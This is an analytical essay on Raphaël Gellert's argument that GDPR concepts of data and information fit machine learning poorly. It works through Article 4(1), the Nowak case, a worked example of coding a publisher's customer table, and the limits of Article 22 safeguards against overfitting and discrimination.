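# Raphaël Gellert on the meaning of data and information in data protection law and machine learning

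## Gellert's question and the legal definition of personal data

In *Comparing definitions of data and information in data protection law*, the legal scholar Raphaël Gellert (2022) argues that European data protection law and machine learning use the words "data" and "information" in different senses. Lawmakers had in mind information that already exists and passes from one holder to another, whereas machine learning infers new knowledge from data. Gellert thinks this mismatch helps to explain why the law regulates machine learning badly. He writes in the abstract that it "ultimately explains" the failure, but in the conclusion that it does so "at least partially".

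The journal *Regulation & Governance* accepted the article on 28 June 2020 and printed it in 2022 (volume 16, pages 156–176), in a special issue on algorithmic regulation that grew out of an academic retreat in October 2017. *Algorithmic regulation*, Ulbricht and Yeung's (2021) introduction to the issue, starts from regulation by algorithms, in which organisations use automated decisions to influence behaviour or manage risk. Gellert instead writes about the regulation of algorithms, meaning the legal rules that bind the people who build and use them. The European Research Council funded the work through INFO-LEG, a project on protecting people against "information-induced harms".

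Gellert posted a working paper on notions of information in data protection in 2019. In August 2020, Hallinan and Gellert returned to the subject in *The Concept of ‘Information’*, where they examine what "information" means in data protection law. Their answers sometimes differ from those in Gellert's solo article.

### The law and the technology

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, is the European Union's main law on the use of information about people. It replaced a 1995 directive and has applied since 25 May 2018. The person whom the information concerns is the "data subject", and the body that decides why and how to use it is the "controller". A controller needs a legal ground, such as consent, and a specific purpose, and may keep the information only for a limited time. The data subject can ask to see the information and, in some circumstances, to have it corrected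 or erased. These duties and rights apply only when somebody is processing personal data, so their scope depends on how that term is defined.

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. Suppose a bank wants to predict which borrowers will default. It could write rules by hand, or it could take the records of ten thousand past loans, each listing the borrower's age, income and whether they repaid, and run a procedure that adjusts a formula until its outputs come close to what happened. The records are the training data and the fitted formula is the model. Given a new applicant, the model returns a probability of default, a number nobody had recorded before.

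A law designed for files clearly applies to the ten thousand records. It is less clear whether it applies to the new number, and this is roughly where Gellert sees the problem. Because "information" is a central word in both data protection law and machine learning, it is easy to assume that machine learning is just another data processing operation, covered by the existing rules in the same way as a filing cabinet.

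### Signs and meanings in Article 4(1)

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The Article 29 Working Party, then the European Union's advisory body on data protection, split this definition into four elements, as Purtova (2018) explains in *The law of everything*: there must be information, it must relate to someone, that person must be identified or identifiable, and they must be a natural person (a human being, as opposed to a company). Lawyers have argued at length about identifiability but have said much less about information, and Hallinan and Gellert find no clear definition of "information" in the GDPR, the earlier legislation or the case law.

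Lee Bygrave, a scholar of data protection law, had tried to fill the gap, partly because of biobanks, where it matters whether a blood sample can count as personal data. As Gellert reports the argument, Bygrave follows the philosopher Luciano Floridi, for whom information is data plus meaning. Data are signs (letters, symbols, patterns) that may represent something in the world, and information is what a person understands on reading them. The figures on a laboratory report are data, and they yield information once a doctor understands from them that the patient is anaemic. On this view, information has no material existence of its own and depends on both the data that carry it and a mind that understands them.

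Gellert has two objections to this account, both taken from information scholars. The first is that it counts every object that can represent something as data, including trees and stones. The second is that what a sign conveys depends on context, so some data may convey nothing. The alternative comes from Rafael Capurro and Birger Hjørland's long 2003 review of the concept of information. They treat information as a sign that depends on somebody's interpretation, so the concept includes both the sign and its meaning. They draw on a scheme with three levels. The syntactic level concerns the signs themselves, the semantic level what the signs mean, and the pragmatic level what they do for the person who receives them.

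If information already includes signs, it is unclear what the word "data" adds. Gellert draws on the historian Daniel Rosenberg to explain how the word acquired its current use. In the eighteenth century, "data" came to mean facts given by experiment. When computers arrived, the word was well established but had few connotations, and people began to use it for information in numerical form. "Data" therefore came to mean the sign part of information through an accident of computing history. Gellert notes that engineers still describe the byte as a unit of digital information.

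This history of the word is persuasive enough, but it is less clear how much it affects what counts as personal data. The choice of account can matter for blood samples. The Working Party thought that tissue was a source of information, not information itself, while the European Court of Human Rights held in *S. and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008) that cell samples were personal data. Hallinan and Gellert side with the court. But a bank's loan records are written signs about people, and they fall under Article 4(1) whether the signs are called "data" or "information". Bygrave also describes information as content "communicated to a person", so both accounts involve a sign, a reader and something passing between them.

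The rest of Gellert's argument depends on this passing of information between people, which this report will call knowledge communication. On this account, information already exists in the form of signs. People store it, retrieve it and pass it on, and it becomes knowledge when a recipient interprets it. Gellert borrows the example of a radar screen. The dots carry information about aircraft because dots and aircraft reliably occur together, and the aircraft are there before anyone looks at the screen.

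Gellert then applies this scheme to the legal definition. "Any information" is the sign, which would explain why the Working Party's examples include drawings, images and voice recordings. "Relating to" is the interpretation, since somebody must have given the sign a meaning to find that it concerns a particular person. Read literally, the definition also equates data with information, since it defines personal data as information. This mapping may be too neat, because Hallinan and Gellert already locate meaning in the first element, "any information". They argue that only information with semantic content can count, because only what others know or could know about a person creates the social risks that the law addresses. They treat the link to an individual as separate and dependent on context.

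### From the definition to the whole law

Gellert then goes much further, reasoning that if the definition of personal data rests on knowledge communication, so does all of data protection law.

The main evidence is the list of operations in Article 4(2), which includes recording, organisation, storage, retrieval, consultation, disclosure and erasure. Gellert compares it with an older description of information science from that field's American professional society and finds that the two overlap almost perfectly. One reason to expect this overlap is that data protection law emerged in the 1970s in response to the computer. Hondius, one of its founders, observed in 1975 that most such laws arranged their provisions "in the same sequence as that followed by computer operations". Computers then mostly performed simple operations in great volume, such as inserting, finding, updating and deleting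 records.

Hondius makes the history plausible, but the list is much weaker evidence. Gellert quotes it from "recording" onward and leaves out the start of the sentence, where the European Union defined processing as "any operation or set of operations which is performed on personal data" and introduced the list with "such as". Because the list only gives examples, an operation missing from it can still fall within the definition. Fitting a model to loan records is an operation performed on those records, and "use" is one of the listed examples in any case. The paper *Algorithms that remember* treats it as settled that data protection law already governs the collection and use of personal data to build models. The drafters also had inference in mind, since two paragraphs later, in Article 4(4), they defined "profiling" as automated processing that evaluates a person, in particular to "analyse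 or predict" things such as health, work performance or economic situation.

The comparison with information science also has a problem. The American society's description begins with the "generation" of information and later mentions its "interpretation" and "transformation", which don't fit well with the idea that information already exists and only needs to be retrieved. Either the two lists are less alike than Gellert says, or the older tradition allowed that information is sometimes made as well as moved.

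It is also unclear whether lawmakers borrowed a theory of information from anyone. Hallinan and Gellert find "no evidence", in the legal texts or the preparatory documents, that the drafters modelled their concept of information on the one used in informatics. They make this point in an argument about DNA, but it is also relevant to Gellert's solo article. Gellert could still argue something looser and closer to what Hondius described, that the drafters wrote rules to suit the machines of their day without any theory of information in mind.

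Gellert also draws evidence from the law's basic principles. Data minimisation limits a controller to the data it needs for its purpose, and purpose limitation bars it from reusing data for purposes incompatible with the original one. In Gellert's view, both rest on the assumption that processing less data leads to less harm, which would make sense if the danger came from the movement of records.

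This is partly right. Under the 1995 directive, whose main principles the GDPR carried over, data had to be "adequate, relevant and not excessive" for the purpose. "Not excessive" limits how much data a controller may process, but "adequate" requires it to have enough, so a bank that judges applicants on too little information may breach the same rule. Purpose limitation restricts what data is used for, not how much is processed. The duty to keep data accurate and up to date may well require a controller to process more. A better argument for Gellert's side would be that all these tests depend on a purpose fixed when the data is collected, and a company that searches its records for patterns may not yet know what it will find or how it will want to use it.

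Hallinan and Gellert come close to making that argument, and their version withstands the objection about Article 4(2). They distinguish two roles that the concept of information plays in the GDPR. The first is to determine whether the law applies, and for that purpose the concept is extremely broad. The second is implicit, since legislators must have had some picture of what people would be handling when they designed the duties and rights. According to Hallinan and Gellert, they pictured settled social facts, stored in a medium that is easy to copy and in a form that a human being could read and understand. The law therefore also applies to kinds of information that legislators did not have in mind when they designed its rules.

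Hallinan and Gellert give the example of a controller's duty to inform people about the processing of their data, in some cases including the categories of data involved, so that they can judge the consequences. This works for a name and address but works badly for a sequenced genome, because what the sequence reveals depends on the state of genetics, and later research may draw from it a fact that nobody could have listed in the notice. The notice also states the purpose of the processing, which does not change with the science, but Hallinan and Gellert argue that a purpose means little to people who don't know what facts the controller holds about them. Someone who agrees to targeted advertising will judge it differently if the advertiser holds only their shoe size than if it also holds information about their sexuality.

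I find this more convincing than the argument from the list.

It also shifts the complaint from what the law covers to how well its duties fit. Purtova approaches that problem from the opposite direction, arguing that almost any information, even about the weather, may soon count as personal data, and that controllers will then be unable to comply with such demanding rules. Purtova welcomes the concept's breadth for now, but sees a danger in attaching the same heavy obligations to everything.

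### Opinions and assessments: the *Nowak* judgment

In autumn 2009, Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an open-book finance examination for the fourth time. The following May he asked the Institute of Chartered Accountants of Ireland for all the personal data it held on him. The institute sent 17 documents but withheld his examination script, and the Irish Data Protection Commissioner considered that such scripts were not generally personal data. The case reached the Irish Supreme Court, which referred it to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

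In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the CJEU held that both Nowak's written exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were his personal data. The Court read "any information" to include subjective material, such as "opinions and assessments", as well as objective facts, as long as it is linked to the person. In an earlier case, an Advocate General, who advises the Court, had said that only facts about an individual could be personal data. Hallinan and Gellert read *Nowak* as ruling out that view. The Court was applying the 1995 directive, but the GDPR repeats the core of its definition word for word.

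The judgment poses a problem for Gellert's reading of "relating to" as an act of interpretation. According to the CJEU, information relates to a person if it is linked to that person by its content, purpose or effect. The link by content fits Gellert's scheme well enough, since the answers show what the candidate knows. The link by effect is harder to fit, because using the script may decide whether Nowak enters the profession, whatever any reader takes the signs to mean. Even the pragmatic level of information does not quite capture this effect, since that level concerns the person who receives the signs, and Nowak had not been allowed to see them.

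*Nowak* also fits poorly with Gellert's larger claim that the law can accommodate only communicated information. The examiner created new information by reading the answers and judging them, and the Court readily treated the resulting comments as personal data. A defender of Gellert can reply that the examiner was human. A person read some signs, interpreted them and wrote down the result, which closely fits the idea of knowledge communication, and the Court did not have to consider a score that a model computes.

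That defence has become harder to maintain. Hallinan and Gellert themselves accept that new information produced by machine learning can be personal data, relying on the Working Party's 2010 opinion on online advertising. In *F.F. v Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (2023), the CJEU ruled on the right to a copy of one's data. According to a summary by the law firm Claeys & Engels, the ruling expressly refers to personal data "generated on the basis of other data", and the person may need to see the context of such data as well. The claim therefore fails if it is about scope, because inferred information about an identifiable person can be personal data, whether a human or a machine inferred it.

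*Nowak* does give Gellert some support on remedies. The CJEU held that a candidate cannot use the right of rectification to correct wrong answers, because the examination was meant to record those errors. It said the answers might be inaccurate if two candidates' scripts had been mixed up, and the examiner's comments might be inaccurate if they did not properly record the examiner's evaluation. These are faults of storage and transmission. The Court gave no example of an evaluation that was accurately recorded but wrong. It did tie accuracy to the purpose of collecting the data, so a court might apply a stricter standard to a credit score than to an examiner's comment. But the examples in *Nowak* would be of little help to an applicant if a bank's model produced a wrong score from correct records.

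## A publisher's customer list prepared for machine learning

Before a model can produce a score, somebody has to prepare the records it will learn from. Gellert illustrates this work with an example from *Data Mining*, a 1996 textbook by Pieter Adriaans and Dolf Zantinge. A magazine publisher wants to aim its advertising at the people most likely to respond, so it searches its customer list for clusters of similar readers. It wants to know, for instance, what the typical car magazine reader is like and whether people interested in cars also tend to be interested in comics.

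The publisher goes through steps that data-mining courses taught for years. *Cases*, a set of lecture slides from Leiden University (Kosters, 2008), lists selecting, cleaning, enriching and coding the data, then mining it and writing a report.

### From invoices to a table

Suppose a fictional reader, Marta Klein, subscribed to a car magazine in March 2011 and to a comic in June 2012. The publisher's invoicing system records the client number, name, address, subscription date and type of magazine for each subscription, so Klein appears in it twice.

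The publisher first has to clean the data. Suppose a clerk typed "Klien" on the second invoice and the system issued a new client number. Until somebody merges the two records, the publisher has one customer who likes cars and another who likes comics, and it will miss the kind of link it is looking for. Kosters also mentions "domain consistency", which means checking that each value is possible, for example that no subscription dates from 1901.

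The publisher then enriches the list with each reader's date of birth, annual income and amount of credit, and with whether they own a car or a house. Gellert notes that the publisher can buy average incomes for whole neighbourhoods, in which case the income in Klein's row is the average for her neighbourhood.

Next comes coding, which makes the records comparable. Suppose the publisher does this at the end of 2012, when Klein is 34.

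| | After enrichment | After coding |
|---|---|---|
| Age | born 14 May 1978 | 30 (the band from 30 to 39) |
| Address | street, number and postcode | area 2 of 4 |
| Annual income | €32,000 | 320 |
| Credit | €8,000 | 80 |
| Owns a car | yes | 1 |
| Owns a house | no | 0 |
| Car magazine since | March 2011 | month 3 |
| Comic since | June 2012 | month 18 |

Exact birth dates and addresses are too detailed for this purpose, because hardly any two readers share them. The months are numbered from 1 for January 2011 to 24 for December 2012, which is good for finding general trends over time. This numbering would be less useful to a publisher interested in Christmas sales, because it doesn't show that months 12 and 24 are both December.

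Gellert mistakenly says that dividing incomes by 100 brings them to the same order of magnitude as the age bands. It turns Klein's income into 320, about ten times her age band, whereas dividing by 1,000 would give 32. The choice of divisor can change which readers are grouped together, even though the facts about them stay the same, because many clustering methods treat each row as a point and group nearby points. For example, one reader might be in the 60 band and earn €32,500, while another is in Klein's own band and earns €38,000. If the publisher divides by 100, the older reader differs from Klein by 30 on age and 5 on income, a straight-line distance of about 30, and the reader in her own band is 60 away. If the publisher divides by 1,000, the distances are about 30 and 6, so Klein is closer to the reader in her own band.

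Kosters has the same freedom when comparing the weekly sales of two shops. Adding up the differences for every product gives a distance of 76, while leaving out bananas, which only one shop sells, gives 36. Kosters notes in the slides that there are "many possibilities".

In the last step, the publisher gives each reader a single row, with a column for every magazine. Klein's row now has a 1 under the car magazine and the comic, and a 0 under every other magazine. The publisher can drop her start dates because it is looking for links between magazines and doesn't need to know when she subscribed.

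Kosters's slides include a small table of this kind, with six customers and nine products. Three of the customers bought products 2, 5 and 7. No other set of three products was bought by half of the customers. Everyone who bought 2 and 7 also bought 5, but only three of the five people who bought 5 also bought 2 and 7. One of the other two bought only product 5. A shop might send that person an advertisement for 2 and 7 based only on what other people bought.

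### Gellert's two definitions

Gellert takes the machine learning sense of "data" from a 2018 data science textbook by John Kelleher and Brendan Tierney, who describe each thing by a set of attributes. A book, for example, is described by its author, title, genre, price, page count and so on. Each datum is one feature, and only a whole set of features represents the book. In the publisher's table, Klein is a row of numbers, and the 30 in that row means very little without the other numbers.

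On this account, data become information once somebody has organised them so that a pattern can emerge. The invoices already recorded both of Klein's subscriptions, but in separate rows. The finished table puts them side by side, so a program can count how often the two 1s occur together.

This idea comes from the DIKW pyramid, which ranks data, information, knowledge and wisdom, each made from the one below. Writers usually credit it to the systems theorist Russell Ackoff, whose 1989 version had an extra level, understanding, that most later versions drop. Frické (2019) explains the levels in *The Knowledge Pyramid*. Data are symbols for observed properties, such as a weather station's daily temperatures. They become information when somebody processes them to answer a question about who, what, when or how many. Knowledge is know-how, which turns information into instructions for controlling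 a system. Wisdom is the judgement needed to pursue good ends, and Ackoff thought people could never hand it over to machines.

Ackoff treats both data and information as symbols for the properties of things, differing only in how useful they are. Many textbooks instead define information as data with meaning, which sounds more like a doctor understanding a laboratory report. *The wisdom hierarchy* (Rowley, 2007) examined how widely read textbooks define data, information, knowledge and wisdom, and Gellert takes from it a distinction between two senses of "meaning". The everyday sense refers to what is in the mind of whoever reads the data, while the other refers to structure, because arranging data to suit a task makes them relevant to it.

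Changing the publisher's table shows how the two differ. Replacing the column headings with X1, X2 and X3 would stop a reader from telling that the 30 is an age, but a clustering program would return the same clusters. Restoring the headings and splitting the table back into one row per subscription would let a person understand every entry, but a program that compares rows could no longer detect which magazines go together.

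Gellert's contrast between two logics rests on this distinction. The publisher retrieves a fact that somebody had stored when it looks Klein up and finds that she takes a comic. Gellert calls this knowledge communication. If the publisher infers from thousands of rows that car enthusiasts in their thirties often take comics too, it learns something that no invoice contained. Gellert calls this knowledge production, and it is the purpose of machine learning.

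The contrast is useful, but the boundary is blurry. Frické points out that a weather station may record every daily temperature in July without recording the average, which somebody then has to calculate. The average is new as well, and computers were calculating averages long before machine learning. Gellert partly accepts this, describing the computer as a calculating machine that offices later adapted for keeping records. Ackoff's account doesn't separate the two logics either. In a passage Frické quotes, information systems "generate, store, retrieve, and process data", and a few words later information is "inferred from data".

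### The law on age bands

Even if the publisher deleted Klein's name from the finished table, her row would very probably still be personal data. Her client number links it to the invoices, and Kosters reports that customers are quite easy to recognise by what they buy.

Several GDPR duties therefore apply to the preparation of the table. The publisher needs a legal ground, and it has to consider whether looking for clusters is compatible with billing, the purpose for which it first collected the data. It generally has to tell Klein about the figures it obtained elsewhere. If it entered a neighbourhood's average income for her and she earns half as much, it may have breached the duty of accuracy. She can also object to direct marketing at any time, including the profiling behind it, and the publisher must then stop using her data for that purpose.

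Much less of the law applies to the choice of ten-year age bands or four area codes. The relevant rules are data minimisation and Article 25. *Federated Machine Learning, Privacy-Enhancing Technologies, and Data Protection Laws in Medical Research* explains that Article 25 requires the controller to protect data "by design" and "by default". Both rules favour coarse categories, which the publisher already has. The age band is also consistent with the accuracy principle, since Klein is in her thirties.

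These duties don't help anyone decide where an age band should begin. If bands start at 30 and 40, Klein, who is 34, is grouped with someone of 39 but not someone of 29. If they start at 25 and 35, Klein is grouped with the 29-year-old instead. Area codes are more troubling, because their boundaries determine whether a poor district shares a code with a rich one. This matters little when the publisher is selling magazines, but a bank could code its loan applicants in the same way.

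The requirements that data be adequate and relevant and that processing be fair come closer. A regulator could probably use either against area codes that put one ethnic group at a disadvantage. But neither includes a test for judging an age band, let alone the divisor for incomes, even though that divisor determined who Klein's nearest neighbour was. Gellert is concerned with this gap. The GDPR does much to regulate which facts the publisher may hold and why, but very little to regulate how the publisher arranges them for learning.

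But a different concept of information probably did not create the gap. The list of operations in Article 4(2), as Gellert quotes it, includes "structuring", "adaptation or alteration" and "alignment or combination". These terms describe well what the publisher did when it built the final table, coded the records and enriched them. On Gellert's account, structuring is also the operation that turns data into information. The legislators had thought of it but attached no specific rule to it. They may have preferred broad principles to rules about statistical technique, in which case the gap would exist whatever their concept of information.

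### Representation and the pyramid

Gellert's definition of data has a related weakness. He describes a shift from data that represent things to data that abstract from them, but in an endnote he concedes that abstraction is "a specific modality of representation" and thanks Jake Goldenfein for the point. Kelleher and Tierney's attributes of a book would make a good library catalogue entry, and catalogues are a classic tool for retrieving information that already exists. The publisher's invoices also described each subscription by five features before anyone considered mining them.

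The reason for choosing the features changes. The invoicing system needs Klein's full address so that her magazine arrives. The clustering program needs the address reduced to an area so that it can compare her with other people. This difference in purpose doesn't require two definitions of data.

The pyramid is an even weaker support. Ten years before the 2019 article, Frické called the hierarchy "unsound and methodologically undesirable" in *The knowledge pyramid*. One of Frické's objections is that nobody can deduce general information, such as the statement that all rattlesnakes are dangerous, from any number of observations of particular rattlesnakes. Another is that data already contain theory. When a needle on a dial points to 2, only somebody who relies on a theory of the instrument can record this as 2 volts. Frické also thinks that the pyramid encourages people to collect data blindly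 in the hope that they will turn into information. The philosopher Karl Popper mocked this habit with the story of a man who wrote down everything he observed and left his notes to the Royal Society.

The logical objection matters little for machine learning, because practitioners don't usually claim to have proved that all car enthusiasts read comics. They estimate how often this is true, and careful practitioners check the estimate on new cases. The objection about theory is more serious. Before it had any results, the publisher had decided that income and car ownership might matter and that height, for example, did not. It also chose the coding with a particular kind of pattern in mind. Knowledge is therefore used to produce the data at the bottom of the pyramid, as well as being derived from the data near the top.

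This makes the pyramid a poor description of how people do machine learning, but it helps Gellert's practical case, because if the publisher's assumptions shape the table, there is more reason for someone else to examine them.

Gellert may also be reading too much into the pyramid. Frické holds that it concerns semantic information, which involves meaning and truth, while Gellert uses it to show that machine learning doesn't need meaning in anyone's mind. Machine learning also depends on the pyramid less than Gellert suggests. Kosters teaches the whole process, from selecting the data to reporting the results, without mentioning the pyramid.

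### Features that nobody chose

In the publisher's example, people choose every feature. Banks and insurers still often work this way, using tables whose columns someone has picked. But neural networks, models built from layers of adjustable numbers, learn many of their features during training. For example, engineers used to write programs to detect edges and corners in photographs. Training on the raw pixels now produces such detectors without anyone specifying them.

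A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text. They first cut the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and give each distinct token a number. A program usually chooses the tokens by a simple rule, such as repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols. Each number points to a long list of values, which start out random. Whenever the model predicts badly, the training procedure slightly adjusts these values and the rest of the network.

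Suppose the training text includes the sentence "Marta Klein, 34, has collected comics since she was at school." Nobody assigns Klein to an age band or gives her a row in a table.

Cutting text into tokens is the nearest equivalent to the publisher's coding, but it normally preserves the text, so a program can turn the tokens back into the original sentence. The publisher's coding discarded detail, and nobody can recover 14 May 1978 from the number 30. What Gellert calls abstraction happens later, inside the network, where a person's age may correspond to some pattern across thousands of unlabelled values. Developers don't put such patterns there, though researchers can sometimes identify them afterwards.

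Developers still make many choices by hand. They decide which websites and books to include, filter out spam, remove duplicates and set the proportions of news, fiction and computer code. After the main training, they often add examples of good answers that people have written or rated. Most of this work resembles the selection and cleaning on Kosters's list rather than the choice of an age band.

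Gellert's definition of information fits language models badly because it locates the useful structure in the dataset, where the publisher put it, whereas most of a language model's structure forms inside the network during training. The broader idea of knowledge production still applies, since the model can produce statements that nobody had stored. But if lawmakers responded to Gellert's argument by regulating how companies structure their datasets, their rules would cover the publisher's age bands and miss most of the features that a language model uses.

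## Article 22 of the GDPR and the safeguards on automated decisions

When a bank uses a model to reject an applicant without human involvement, Article 22 is the most relevant provision of the GDPR. Gellert uses it as the test case for his argument and focuses on its safeguards.

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The three exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by European or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) requires the controller to let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards.

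Gellert adds an explanation of the decision to this list, as part of the right to express one's point of view. Recital 71 mentions an explanation, while Article 22(3) doesn't. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret the GDPR, but they create no rights by themselves. Gellert also presents Article 22 as new, although Article 15 of the 1995 directive already contained a similar right.

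### Eight steps

The main evidence in the test case comes from Lehr and Ohm (2017), in *Playing with the Data*, who divide machine learning into eight steps. A lender that Pasquale (2025) invents in *Data Access and AI Explainability* is useful for following them. The lender holds 500 data points on each of 100,000 past borrowers, including the websites they visited, the food they bought and the music they played. Of these borrowers, 10,000 defaulted and another 10,000 paid late. With some details filled in, its work would go like this:

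1. Problem definition: the lender decides what to predict. Default and profit are different targets, because a borrower who keeps paying late fees may earn the lender more than one who pays on time.
2. Data collection: it gathers the 500 data points.
3. Data cleaning: it removes implausible values.
4. Summary statistics review: it looks at totals and averages, and notices that one borrower in ten defaulted. A model that always predicted "no default" would therefore be right 90% of the time and quite useless.
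5. Data partitioning: it sets aside, say, 20,000 borrowers on whom to test the model later.
6. Model selection: it chooses a type of model, such as a simple points system or a neural network.
7. Model training: a program adjusts the model to the other 80,000 borrowers.
8. Model deployment: the model scores new applicants, and the lender accepts or refuses them.

Lehr and Ohm call the first seven steps of machine learning "playing with the data" and the eighth step the "running model". According to Gellert, they argue that the GDPR's safeguards address only the eighth step.

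The two stages overlap a little. Pasquale's lender also cleans the data of a new applicant, Alice, and deletes a record of fifty visits to a newspaper's website in one day, because nobody in the training data had made more than twenty. If Alice wanted to contest that deletion, she would have to question a rule that came out of the earlier steps.

The charge is largely right as a description of Article 22(3), though. All three rights let a person respond to a decision already made about them. An employee who reviews Alice's refusal can correct her address or take account of her new job. But the employee would struggle to see that the model is unreliable for people like Alice, since one case isn't enough evidence of that.

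### How training can harm a group

Gellert uses discrimination as his example. In its guidelines on automated decisions, the Article 29 Working Party recommends frequent checks of datasets for bias. Lehr and Ohm accept that biased or unrepresentative data cause much of the discrimination, but point out that overfitting can cause it too. A model overfits when it follows its training data so closely that it picks up chance patterns in that data and does worse on new cases.

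An example with invented numbers shows how this could hurt one group more than another. A bank has accurate records of 10,000 past loans. It made 9,500 of them in 19 towns, 500 in each, and the other 500 in 50 villages, ten in each. Most of the villagers belong to an ethnic minority. The true risk of default is 10% everywhere. The bank's model estimates a separate default rate for each place, and the bank refuses anyone from a place where at least 20% of past borrowers defaulted.

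A town would need 100 defaults among its 500 borrowers to reach that limit. With a true risk of 10%, this practically never happens. A village needs only two defaults among its ten borrowers, and the chance of two or more is about 26%. The bank will therefore refuse everyone from about 13 of the 50 villages, although they are as likely to repay as anyone else. In about 17 other villages nobody defaulted, so the model rates their residents as perfectly safe, but the bank would have lent to them anyway.

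Testing the model on borrowers held out from its training data might not reveal the problem. The 13 villages account for roughly 1.3% of borrowers, so errors there would hardly change the model's overall accuracy. To find the problem, someone would have to compare the results for villagers and townspeople. The bank could then treat the villages as one area, or pull the estimate for each small place towards the national average.

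The example works, but it doesn't entirely separate data from training. Every record is correct and the villagers appear in their true proportion, but ten loans are too few to estimate a village's default rate, so more data would have helped as much as a simpler model. Gellert himself says the guidelines also warn against over-reliance on correlations, and the bank relies too much on a chance correlation between a village and default.

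The choice of problem can also produce unequal errors. Hildebrandt (2019), in *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, discusses COMPAS, software that American courts use to score the risk that someone will reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, it wrongly rated Black people as high-risk more often than white people. Hildebrandt traces this partly to the training data and partly to the design, since nobody had set the system the task of evening out such errors.

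In explaining overfitting, Gellert mistakenly says that the balance between accuracy on the training data and success on other data "is known as the free lunch theorem". This balance is usually called the bias–variance trade-off. Making a model more flexible helps it capture real patterns but also makes it more likely to fit noise. The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert proved, partly with William Macready, say roughly that no learning or search algorithm beats the others when their performance is averaged over all possible problems. Hildebrandt takes this to mean in practice that an algorithm tuned to one task isn't guaranteed to work on new data or another task. Gellert's mistake doesn't affect the discrimination example, which depends only on the trade-off.

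### Is the concept of information to blame?

Gellert draws on several critics who had already found data protection law ill-suited to machine learning. Katja de Vries wrote in 2016 that no informational right had yet "encountered a profiling algorithm as a profiling algorithm". She accepted that the law covers such algorithms, but thought something is lost when lawyers translate them into questions of security, proportionality or control over one's data. Seda Gürses and Joris van Hoboken argued in 2017 that consent and purpose limitation presuppose that companies plan software before releasing it, whereas companies now adjust their services continuously in response to users. In 2019 Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt criticized the law for concentrating on the data that go into a system and neglecting what comes out.

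These criticisms are compatible with Gellert's explanation but do little to confirm it. Gürses and van Hoboken, for instance, describe a change in how companies make software, which would cause problems for a law that relies on fixed purposes, whatever its drafters thought information was. Gellert concedes that citing known shortcomings doesn't by itself validate his hypothesis. He also names two problems that have other causes, which he sets aside as questions of scope. Machine learning often uses anonymous data, which the GDPR doesn't cover, and it often harms people as members of a group, while the GDPR protects individuals.

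The second explanation is hard to dismiss in the case of the villages. The refused villagers share a problem that none of them can see from their own file, but Article 22(3) gives each of them a separate right to contest their own decision. Even a legislature that understood machine learning perfectly could have written individual rights like these, and they would still be poor at exposing overfitting. The individual nature of the rights therefore explains the failure at least as well as a difference in definitions does.

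The history also supports Gellert less than he suggests. He anticipates the objection that data protection was about profiling from the start, and replies that the profiles people feared in the 1960s and 1970s were dossiers of stored records, unlike the products of modern algorithms. But Pasquale notes that by the 1960s the American firm Fair Isaac was already assigning points to parts of people's credit histories. Lenders used the totals to judge how people would behave. The arithmetic was much simpler than a neural network's, but the score was new information inferred from old records. Gellert could still answer that lawmakers worried more about the dossiers, and he cites literature from the period in which they were the greater concern.

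### Duties before deployment

The GDPR also has rules that apply before a model scores anyone. The duties of adequacy and accuracy cover the training records, and ten loans are arguably too few for judging a whole village. Article 25, on data protection by design, also applies, but according to *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (2020) it mainly affects how much data a controller collects, how extensively it processes them and who has access.

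Article 35 bears more directly on how a model is built. It requires a controller to assess the impact of high-risk processing before it begins, which explicitly includes systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions about them. A bank that took this seriously would compare the model's errors across groups. Gellert mentions Article 35 but describes such provisions as "mostly formal and procedural". This is fair, because the bank has to look for risks and plan how to reduce them, but the article sets no limit on how much worse a model may perform for one group.

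Recital 71 is more specific, calling on controllers to use "appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures" for profiling, to minimise the risk of errors and to prevent discriminatory effects. This clearly covers choosing a model that doesn't treat two defaults in a village as a pattern. As with the structuring of data, the drafters had evidently thought about statistical method, but they put most of this in a recital instead of an article.

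Hildebrandt goes further and argues that purpose limitation, one of the law's oldest principles, suits machine learning well. In Tom Mitchell's textbook definition, a program learns if its measured performance at some task improves with experience. Somebody therefore has to choose the task and the measure before learning starts, and needs a purpose to choose them sensibly. Hildebrandt cites a rule that J. van der Lei proposed for medical informatics in 1991, that people should use data only for the purpose for which they collected them. Van der Lei was concerned with whether conclusions drawn from patient records were valid.

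Hildebrandt describes a case in which researchers trained a model on hospital records to identify pneumonia patients at low risk, whom doctors might send home. The model was highly accurate on the data, but it treated asthma, chest pain and recent heart problems as signs of low risk. Doctors saw at once that these conditions raise the risk. Hospitals routinely admitted such patients, and the care they received may have explained why they did better. The researchers wanted to know which patients could do without treatment, but the records showed how patients fared after receiving it.

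This is a good but incomplete answer to Gellert's view that purpose limitation exists to reduce the quantity of processing. Hildebrandt accepts that a purpose in law is different from a task in machine learning, and a legal purpose can be much vaguer. "Assessing credit risk" is probably specific enough for a bank's privacy notice but leaves open almost every choice in the eight steps. The bank with the 50 villages overfitted its model even though its purpose was clear.

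### Data as the wrong target

Purtova and Newell (2025) argue instead in *Against Data Fixation* that the GDPR is imprecise because it tackles a broad range of digital problems by regulating personal data, even where data don't cause them. They distinguish semantic problems, which depend on meaning, from syntactic ones, which don't. Their article came out of INFO-LEG, the project that also funded Gellert's.

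The project's final report, *Understanding information for legal protection of people against information-induced harms*, published on the European Commission's research portal CORDIS, recommends rules on access and use for cases such as someone reading about another person's health or family life, where the intrusion depends on what the information means to the reader. Algorithmic discrimination and the manipulation of consumers can happen without anyone understanding the data. For these, the report favours updated sector-specific laws and rules on the design and use of software.

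The bank's refusal to lend to the villagers belongs to the second type, since nobody at the bank needs to know or think anything about the villages. Gellert's two logics resemble this division, but his remedy differs. If Purtova and Newell are right, a better legal definition of data would have limited use, because the law would still regulate data when it should regulate lending.

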